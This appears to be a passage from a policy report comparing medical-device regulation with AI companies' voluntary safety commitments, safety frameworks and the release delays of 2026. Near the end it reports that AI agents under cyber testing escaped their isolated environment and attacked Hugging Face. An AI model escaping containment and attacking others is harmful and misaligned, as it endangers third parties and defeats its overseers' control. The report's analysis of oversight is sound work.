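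Companies with more recalls in the previous two years took longer to submit their next product. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's own recalls was associated with a 75-day delay, while the same increase in rivals' recalls was associated with submitting 42 days earlier. The response was strongest in markets with few competitors and came almost entirely from companies that made many types of device.

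Guidant, which made implantable heart defibrillators, is an extreme example. After patient deaths and device failures, it recalled several of its best-selling models in 2005 and didn't submit a new defibrillator to the FDA for six years. Its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new ones in quick succession.

*Product Recalls and New Product Development*, a later version of the study from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, gives smaller numbers. A recall delayed a company's own next product by up to 43 days and cost it more than $10 million in revenue. Rivals' recalls sped up new products by more than two weeks, but only at companies that were publicly traded or had a broad range of products.

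A recall therefore penalizes the company that sold the faulty device by putting it behind its competitors. It may also encourage those competitors to hurry, but there is no direct evidence that they test less. They could move staff from other projects or submit finished work sooner. The later version found no link between how quickly companies submitted products after a recall and the quality of those products. In the earlier version, recalls of exactly the same type of product were associated with a 13-day delay among rivals. Those companies may have stopped to check their own devices for the same fault, although the study didn't test this.

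### Software faults in recall records

Recalls also give outsiders a public record of software failures. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* examined 1,845 American recalls between January 2009 and May 2011 and attributed 15% of them to software. *Evidence-based clinical engineering* describes a study by Alemzadeh and colleagues of 5,294 recalls between 2006 and 2011. Computers were involved in 1,210 of them, and software caused 64% of those, or about 15% of the total.

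*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower share. Of 43,100 recalls of 510(k) devices, 9% had software causes, and manufacturers were still investigating the cause of another 9%. The study covered different devices and years from the other two and relied on the causes in FDA records, so the lower share doesn't mean that software became safer after those studies.

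Chen and colleagues examined 162 recalls of devices that used AI or machine learning and traced 46% to software. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 75% of 113 recalls to software, using a broader category of software issues. A high share is unsurprising because some of these products are little more than software. Companies had recalled only 40 of the 691 AI devices in the second study (5.8%).

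None of these studies separates manufacturers that followed IEC 62304 from those that didn't. A safer design process would reduce recalls, but better complaint handling under ISO 13485 could increase them by revealing more faults. Recall counts alone therefore can't show which standard worked.

### Same standards, different checkers

The EU and the US check devices against similar standards in different ways, which allows a rough comparison. In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) studied new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices. Among more than 200 devices approved in both markets, those that reached the EU first had 2.9 times the rate of safety alerts and recalls of those that reached the US first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The size of the difference is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance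 alone.

Better safety didn't always require a slower review. OrthoBuzz (2016) points out that in the same study, the FDA approved orthopaedic devices faster than the EU. But for heart devices, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, found that European approval came three to seven years before American approval in their sample, and that only 7 of the 27 devices approved in Europe had also received FDA approval.

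The difference in recalls can't be attributed to the checkers alone, because the two systems also required different evidence. In the EU, a device had to perform as intended and be likely to be safe, while the FDA also required evidence that a high-risk device was effective. Companies may also have taken their riskier products to the EU first, or fixed faults there before applying in the US.

### Europe's private certifiers

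EU governments authorise private certifiers, called notified bodies, to assess devices. A manufacturer can choose a notified body in any EU country and pays it for the assessment, so a certifier known for being slow or strict may lose business. AI developers likewise choose many of their outside assessors.

Competition between certifiers matters because a manufacturer needs approval from only one. If, hypothetically, each certifier had a 5% chance of accepting an inadequate application and decided independently, the chance that at least one of n certifiers would accept it would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ. A company willing to try 20 in turn would have a 64% chance of success, and the EU had roughly 80 certifiers at the time of the PIP scandal. Applying repeatedly takes time and money, but the example shows how a system can approve many inadequate applications even when the average certifier rejects nearly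 all of them.

In 2012, journalists from the BMJ and The Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a hip implant with known design problems and found certifiers willing to help them bring it to market.

Outsiders could rarely check a certifier's work. Wild and colleagues could not get the clinical evidence that notified bodies had relied on, so they used other data. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reproduces an email in which a certifier described itself as "working on behalf of the manufacturer" and treated clinical data as commercially sensitive. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that when researchers asked 192 manufacturers for data on devices with British safety alerts, only four supplied it.

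Public regulators can have conflicts of interest too. In another part of her dissertation, Stern studied votes at 110 meetings of the FDA's expert advisory committees. Members with financial conflicts were 18% more likely to vote for a new device. The pattern came from members with ties to the applicant's competitors, perhaps because one company's approval makes the next company's easier.

### The PIP breast implants

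In March 2010, French inspectors found that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. About 300,000 women in 65 countries had received PIP's implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never examined the company's purchasing records or had the implants tested. Either step might have exposed the fraud.

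The rules didn't clearly require TÜV Rheinland to do more. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's responsibility until 2021, when the Paris appeal court found it liable to some of the victims.

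The PIP case did not involve software, and it involved deliberate deception, so it is weak evidence of how often certifiers miss ordinary mistakes. PIP also cut costs by using bad materials rather than by shortening its tests. But its certificate gave customers the impression that somebody had verified its products, when TÜV Rheinland had mostly checked the procedures and records that PIP chose to show.

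### The defence of the European system and the reforms

Supporters of private certification argue that it brings useful devices to patients sooner. Certifiers can also hire specialists more easily than a government agency, and a certifier known for carelessness may lose customers or its authorisation. BCG's *EU medical device approval safety assessment* (2011) reports growing concern among companies that a stricter process would do little for patient safety. It cites two American studies that estimated recall rates for 510(k) devices at 0.45% and 0.16%.

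Those figures come from the US, so they don't establish that the European system was safe. BCG also compared recalls in the two markets directly, but an American device industry association funded the comparison, which, according to the 2012 review of device regulation, had not been peer reviewed. Hwang and colleagues' later study is better evidence, and it found a higher risk for devices that entered the EU first.

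After PIP, the EU kept private certifiers but supervised them more closely. In 2013, the European Commission recommended surprise visits to manufacturers. The Medical Device Regulation, which took full effect in May 2021, requires at least one surprise audit every five years, stronger clinical evidence and, for some high-risk devices, an extra review by independent experts. It also moved much medical software into higher risk categories, so more software makers need a certifier.

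Certifiers had to apply for authorisation again, and only about 20 were authorised when the law took effect. A smaller group is easier to supervise, but the reduction also created a shortage of certifiers. In 2023, the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to meet the new requirements.

Manufacturers complain that the delays discourage innovation. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* says that until recently the evidence for this came largely from the companies themselves. It describes a 2026 economic model in which longer assessments use up part of a device's patent term. In the model, three more years of protection for the highest-risk devices would increase development for the EU market by about 13%. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions and doesn't measure whether the reforms made devices safer.

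Software companies are also unsure what the new rules require. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* finds that a lack of knowledge can keep start-ups out of the market and force manufacturers to pay for extra expertise. Stern's results suggest that clearer guidance could reduce that burden without weakening the tests.

### Separating the standard from the regulator

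Device makers follow ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 in markets where a regulator or certifier can block sales of their products. If they test more than they otherwise would, the cause could be the standards, the threat of blocked sales, or the threat of lawsuits over injuries.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared types of device for which the FDA had loosened its approval requirements with types for which it had not. Loosening the requirements increased the number and quality of new technologies and brought in more companies. Deaths and serious injuries did not measurably increase, and for some types of device they fell, possibly because weaker regulation left manufacturers more exposed to lawsuits. The FDA chose established devices that it considered suitable for lighter rules, so the result may not apply to new or more dangerous ones. Still, the result suggests that legal liability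 can sometimes replace part of the pressure that approval requirements put on manufacturers.

Researchers could better estimate the effect of IEC 62304 by comparing software recalls for devices whose makers declared conformity with it in their 510(k) applications against recalls for similar devices whose makers used another method. Careful companies may be more likely to declare conformity, so the comparison would work best within the same company, before and after it adopted the standard. To learn whether the standard also keeps competition from shortening testing, researchers would need companies' internal test schedules, including those for products where a rival was about to launch.

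## The White House and Seoul commitments

Makers of aircraft and medical devices follow voluntary standards partly because an outside body can refuse to approve their products. AI developers faced no such check when they made their first joint safety promises. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In May 2024, sixteen companies made further safety promises at a summit in Seoul (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024).

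### Eight promises to the White House

The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both staff and outsiders
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft
4. reward outsiders who find and report faults
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images
6. publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests
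7. research risks to society, such as bias
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promised to red-team "all major public releases of new models within scope". They agreed to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, tool use, self-replication and bias. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including "the safety evaluations conducted". The text doesn't specify how long testing should last, how many testers to use or when the report is due.

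Even the promise to test before release is less definite in the commitments than in the White House's summary of them. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, quoted the summary, which promised "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release". The red-teaming commitment doesn't specify when the tests should happen. The reporting commitment refers to tests of a model's fitness for deployment, which implies that at least some happen before release.

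The July text covered only models more powerful than anything already on the market. A company behind its rivals could therefore release its best model untested without breaking the commitments, even though a company trying to catch up has a strong reason to hurry. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model. This change covered the best models of companies that were behind, but still left out any new model weaker than the company's best, however many people would use it.

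White House officials acknowledged that some companies were already doing part of what they promised, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. Most had internal red-teaming, but they had never all agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. Any effect of the commitments on testing is therefore most likely to appear in outside tests. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that the commitments did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

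### What Seoul added

The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, "including before deploying that model or system", according to AGORA's text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They also agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable. In the UK government's paraphrase, the signatories would "not develop or deploy" a model if safeguards could not keep it below those thresholds.

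That last promise could delay a release indefinitely. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the text doesn't specify how long a company must test whether a model has crossed one. A company that cuts its tests short is less likely to find a dangerous capability, and so less likely to have to stop.

The companies agreed to tell the public how they were implementing the commitments. They could withhold information that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do more harm than good, but they were still supposed to share more detail with governments and other trusted bodies.

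The only firm deadline in either set of commitments was for publishing a safety framework, which each Seoul signatory had to do before the next summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Anyone could check whether a company met this deadline, but a company that tested every new model for three days could plausibly claim to have kept all its promises about testing.

### How the White House signatories scored

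In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched what the 16 signatories had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met, and leaks and press reports didn't count.

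Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. Companies earned about half of the points, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about 50% of the time, which puts the scorers roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team settled the disagreements, many of which Wang and colleagues attribute to the vague wording of the commitments.

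The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83%, Google 80%, and Meta and Amazon 67%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. They did best on marking AI-generated content, with 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got those points automatically.

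The results for testing and reporting were uneven:

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 4 to 13 |
| External red-teaming | 4 to 13 |
| Red-teaming of all the listed risks | 2 |
| Reporting capabilities | 16 |
| Reporting inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Reporting safety evaluations | 4 to 13 |
| Reporting the adversarial tests behind a release decision | 4 to 13 |

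The ranges are inferences. Wang and colleagues list every indicator that at least 14 or at most three companies met, so between four and 13 companies must have met each of the others. At least three signatories therefore published too little to show that they had red-teamed their models even internally. Some of them may have had little to test, since a few signatories mostly don't develop models.

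Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. At least three did not earn the point for reporting their safety evaluations, and such reports can put customers off. Companies may therefore be most likely to keep a promise to publish when it covers information they would have published anyway.

None of the indicators measures how long a company tested, so OpenAI earned all three points for red-teaming in the year it compressed its tests of GPT-4o into one week.

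### Forum members and the limits of public evidence

The six top-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Their listed scores average 77% (the paper's text gives 74%), while the other ten companies averaged 39%. This gap does not by itself show that membership makes companies keep their promises.

One indicator gave most of its points for Forum membership, but each indicator is worth only about three percentage points. A more likely explanation is that the members already differed from the other companies. They are among the largest AI developers, and they have flagship models that outsiders want to examine and the staff to write long technical reports. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July 2023 signatories, which include all six members, had business practices that suited the commitments better.

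Inflection signed in July 2023 with the others but never joined the Forum. It scored 37%, about the same as the companies that signed in September, so signing early was not enough to produce a high score. But it's not possible to tell from one small company whether joining the Forum would have raised its score.

Amazon and Meta offer a better test because they joined the Forum in May 2024, ten months after signing the White House commitments. Researchers could compare what each company published before and after joining. However, both companies signed the Seoul commitments the same month they joined, so the two influences would be hard to separate.

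The scores measure what companies disclosed, and only indirectly what they did. Apart from the reporting commitment, companies never promised to publish evidence of their actions. A company with excellent security for its model weights might score zero because it kept the details secret, while another might earn a point for describing tests that it carried out badly.

Whether a company has kept its commitments can depend on how they are interpreted, as with bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding faults. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's programme excluded faults in its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI the point for including AI systems in its programme. OpenAI may have changed the programme by then,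 or the assessors may have interpreted a vague promise differently. Stein-Perlman thought that a programme with many exclusions arguably met the commitment.

He found a clearer shortfall in testing, where Microsoft and Meta did not appear to check whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments list this risk. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

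### The deadline for safety frameworks

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in early 2025, lists published frameworks from ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written theirs before the Seoul summit. The other seven were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, and xAI published a draft on 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened.

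The timing of the safety frameworks is the best evidence that either set of commitments changed what companies did. Seven companies published this new kind of document after promising to, at least two of them within days of the deadline. Growing concern about AI might be why the companies wrote frameworks, but it doesn't explain why those two were published that week.

xAI's draft applied to future models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. The final version came out in August 2025, about three months late.

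Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu missed the deadline, and the commitments contain no penalty for being late. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Of the four companies that signed later, Magic had a framework by early 2025, but Nvidia, 01.AI and Minimax did not. A later copy of METR's list includes one from Nvidia, which brought the number of signatories with frameworks to twelve out of twenty.

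A published framework could also fall short of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of that promise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve frameworks. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The study also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

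### System cards that came late or not at all

Companies usually keep their White House promise to report on safety tests by publishing a system card. The table gives the release dates of some prominent products and the publication dates of their system cards.

| Product | Release | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
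| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |

Google told TechCrunch that it had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro at first because the release was experimental. It said it had tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. However, paying subscribers could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from the first day, and Google opened it to free users within a week. The White House commitments cover significant public releases and make no exception for experimental ones.

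In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments with this release. Google replied that it was fulfilling them. Both sides could defend their position because neither set of commitments has a deadline for reporting on a model. A report published three weeks after a model's release still complies with the wording, but customers and outside researchers lack it until then.

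OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a separate system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model. This is a reasonable reading of the White House text, since OpenAI already had a more capable model, o1. In May 2025, OpenAI added some safety results for GPT-4.1 to a new website for its evaluations.

A less capable model can still behave worse, which weakens that explanation. AI safety researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o after he and his colleagues trained both on insecure code. A rule based only on capability would exempt a model like GPT-4.1 from reporting, even though developers were building products on it.

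A late card doesn't prove that the tests were late or short. Staff may finish testing before the launch and then need weeks to write up the results, and a company in a hurry can save time by postponing the writing. Outsiders can't tell whether the tests were late or short unless the card gives their dates.

The leading companies became more punctual in the second half of 2025. Legal duties took effect in the EU in August 2025 and in California in January 2026, so voluntary promises are only one possible cause.

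### A second scoring in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a more recent period. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, funds and publishes the index. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using their own judgement to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

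Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The next table compares each company's grades for testing and disclosure with its record on the Seoul promise.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Safety framework by June 2026 | Grade for risk assessment | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Published | C+ | B+ |
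| OpenAI | Yes | Published | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Published | C+ | B- |
| Meta | Yes | Published | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Published | D- | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | None | F | D |
| Mistral | Yes | None | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | None | F | D- |

Z.ai and Mistral still had no framework almost 16 months after the deadline. Their grades for risk assessment were no better than those of the two companies that had never signed. Four companies are too few to prove anything, but a signature seems to be weak evidence about a company's testing if the company doesn't act on it.

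The Future of Life Institute, which sponsors the ranking, organised a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. One of the ranking's indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. That indicator can hardly explain the ranking, because Z.ai got a D for information sharing even though its chief executive was the only company leader who had signed. The choice of experts may matter more, because the institute picked the panel and keeps individual grades confidential.

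Among the four companies they share, both scorings rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, followed by Google and then Meta. Both depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves, so their agreement is limited evidence that the ranking is accurate. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Its reviewers also criticised companies for retreating from published promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain why.

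### Changes in reporting

Frontier developers publish more about safety than they did in 2023, probably in part because of the Seoul deadline. They also exchange more information privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026, the Forum said that members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident were involved.

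The published reports still omit much of what a reader needs to judge a release. The index's reviewers found almost no independent review of companies' own safety evaluations. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the index examined. OpenAI said in the survey that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

### Changes in scheduling

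There is no comparable evidence that the commitments led companies to test for longer. Outside testing did become more common after 2023, but companies were slow to keep some of their promises about access. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK's institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not done so by late April 2024.

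A company can also test a model before public release but after wide internal use has begun. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute when its external testing took place relative to internal use. It said that the testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". This does not break the White House commitments, which cover public releases.

Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, showing what the commitments led them to do. To cover testing times, the report would need the start and end dates of tests on the last few models before a company signed and the first few afterwards, and the dates of any launch the company moved to allow more testing. Companies already have these records and could publish them without revealing how to misuse a model.

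## Company safety frameworks and the delays of 2026

A safety framework is more likely to delay a release than anything else the Seoul signatories promised, because it specifies in advance which test results should stop a release. Until 2026, outsiders had little evidence of whether this worked. Between July and November of that year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each paused training or held back a model, and their reasons help show how much their frameworks influenced those decisions.

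### From threshold to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the process in the most detail. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up its own development. It rates a model High if the model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

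A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Every covered model goes through automated tests before release. OpenAI decides beforehand what scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Staff send the results to the company's Safety Advisory Group, which can either decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study.

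If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how someone could use it to cause severe harm and how well each safeguard would prevent that. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs such safeguards even during development. The advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

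OpenAI's framework sets no minimum testing time. OpenAI wrote that it needed automated tests partly because it was releasing models more often. The more intensive tests it calls "deep dives" are optional, and it promises outside testing only if it thinks a model warrants it and the testing is "available and feasible". A few days of automated tests could therefore satisfy the framework.

OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under the framework. Fortune (2025) describes this as a change from requiring tests for disinformation risk to considering that risk voluntarily. A company that writes its own standard can thus drop tests without breaking the standard.

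*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from the time, argues that the framework is a weak commitment, partly because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The post also points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about a Critical model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy affected when the company ran its tests. The first version, from September 2023, required a full round of tests at least every three months. Anthropic (2026) records that the company finished one round three days late because staff were improving their methods, and that some tests still lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

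That explanation is plausible, although the change also made the policy easier to follow. It suggests that a standard should specify how much work testers must do, as well as how often.

### What the frameworks allow when a rival cuts corners

Under a clause on "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it has to meet three further conditions:

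- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The reasoning behind the clause is that a safeguard prevents less harm if criminals can get the same help from another company's model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to changes among frontier developers.

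Small increases in risk can add up, however. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless release raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 5%. If OpenAI then relaxed its safeguards and added half a percentage point, it might reasonably call the increase too small to matter. But if five developers each did the same, the chance would rise to 7.5%. A test that each company applies only to the risk it adds may therefore not limit the total.

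The requirement to stay above the rival's standard also gives limited protection, because OpenAI's standard can still fall almost as low as the rival's. Fortune reported criticism of the clause in April 2025.

A rival's conduct can also influence OpenAI's decisions without that clause. The advisory group considers the risk already coming from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require a public announcement when this affects a decision, so outsiders might never know.

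Anthropic went further in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced that pledge with promises that depend on its competitors:

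| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
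| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that situation. Version 3.4 of its framework, which took effect in July 2026, still had an appendix of commitments about competitors.

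Google DeepMind included a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended the safeguards to the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research. This is close to the problem in the race models, where a safe developer loses the prize to an unsafe rival. But Anthropic gave up the pledge in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledged "has not yet arisen".

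GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A company relying on such judgement could be tempted to decide in its own favour. The new policy reduces this temptation, but it does so by making the consequences of crossing a threshold less severe.

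Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, took significant responsibility for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for how easily the policy had given the impression of a binding promise to pause.

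A critic replied in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the right to amend a promise doesn't make the promise conditional. If Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that from the start. The critic has the stronger argument where rivals and regulators are concerned, because they had to plan around the existing text, which contained an unconditional pause.

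Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise of more disclosure. It now publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and it promises outside review for some of these reports. The reviewers may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. They are in a stronger position than METR was when OpenAI's communications and legal team approved METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also sets public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

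### The sequence of delays

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found that the agents ran on its own models, including one it had not released.

The next table lists the delays that followed and what appears to have triggered each.

| Date in 2026 | What the developer held back | Apparent trigger |
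|---|---|---|
| July to August | OpenAI: some research runs, then two weeks of training on models meant for release | The July attack |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | A framework threshold |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned training run of this kind | The attack and the threshold |
| August | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Probably incidents during tests |
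| By mid-September | Meta: a Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
| Late September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | An incident on 20 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results |
| November | Anthropic: initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Its chief executive's judgement |

Only the August restrictions on Astra clearly came from a framework threshold, though the threshold also contributed to the delay of the large run.

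### OpenAI's pauses in August

OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models meant for release. OpenAI announced this two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It gave both the attack and early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

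*Path to Astra* (2026), a later OpenAI post, makes the cause of the two-week pause clearer. OpenAI wrote that the pause came after the attack and that the company used the time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training, which teaches models to act as their developers intend.

The evidence for the framework's influence is much better in the case of Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in hacking ability. The night before publication, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It therefore paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and expanded its tests of the safeguards. OpenAI went from a test result to a public restriction within about a day, and it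 named the threshold responsible.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks. OpenAI had crossed lower thresholds before, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, with added safeguards.

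The July attack may still have made OpenAI more cautious about Astra, even though Astra wasn't involved. Members of OpenAI's technical staff said at a security conference that week that the company was already slowing research to improve security. Government pressure may also have contributed to the delay, because the White House was developing a process for evaluating models before release. An official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily. California's lawsuit over the attack, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, came too late to have caused the August pauses.

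It is harder to judge whether OpenAI did everything its framework required. The 2025 text required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, while some training and evaluation of Astra continued under stricter rules.

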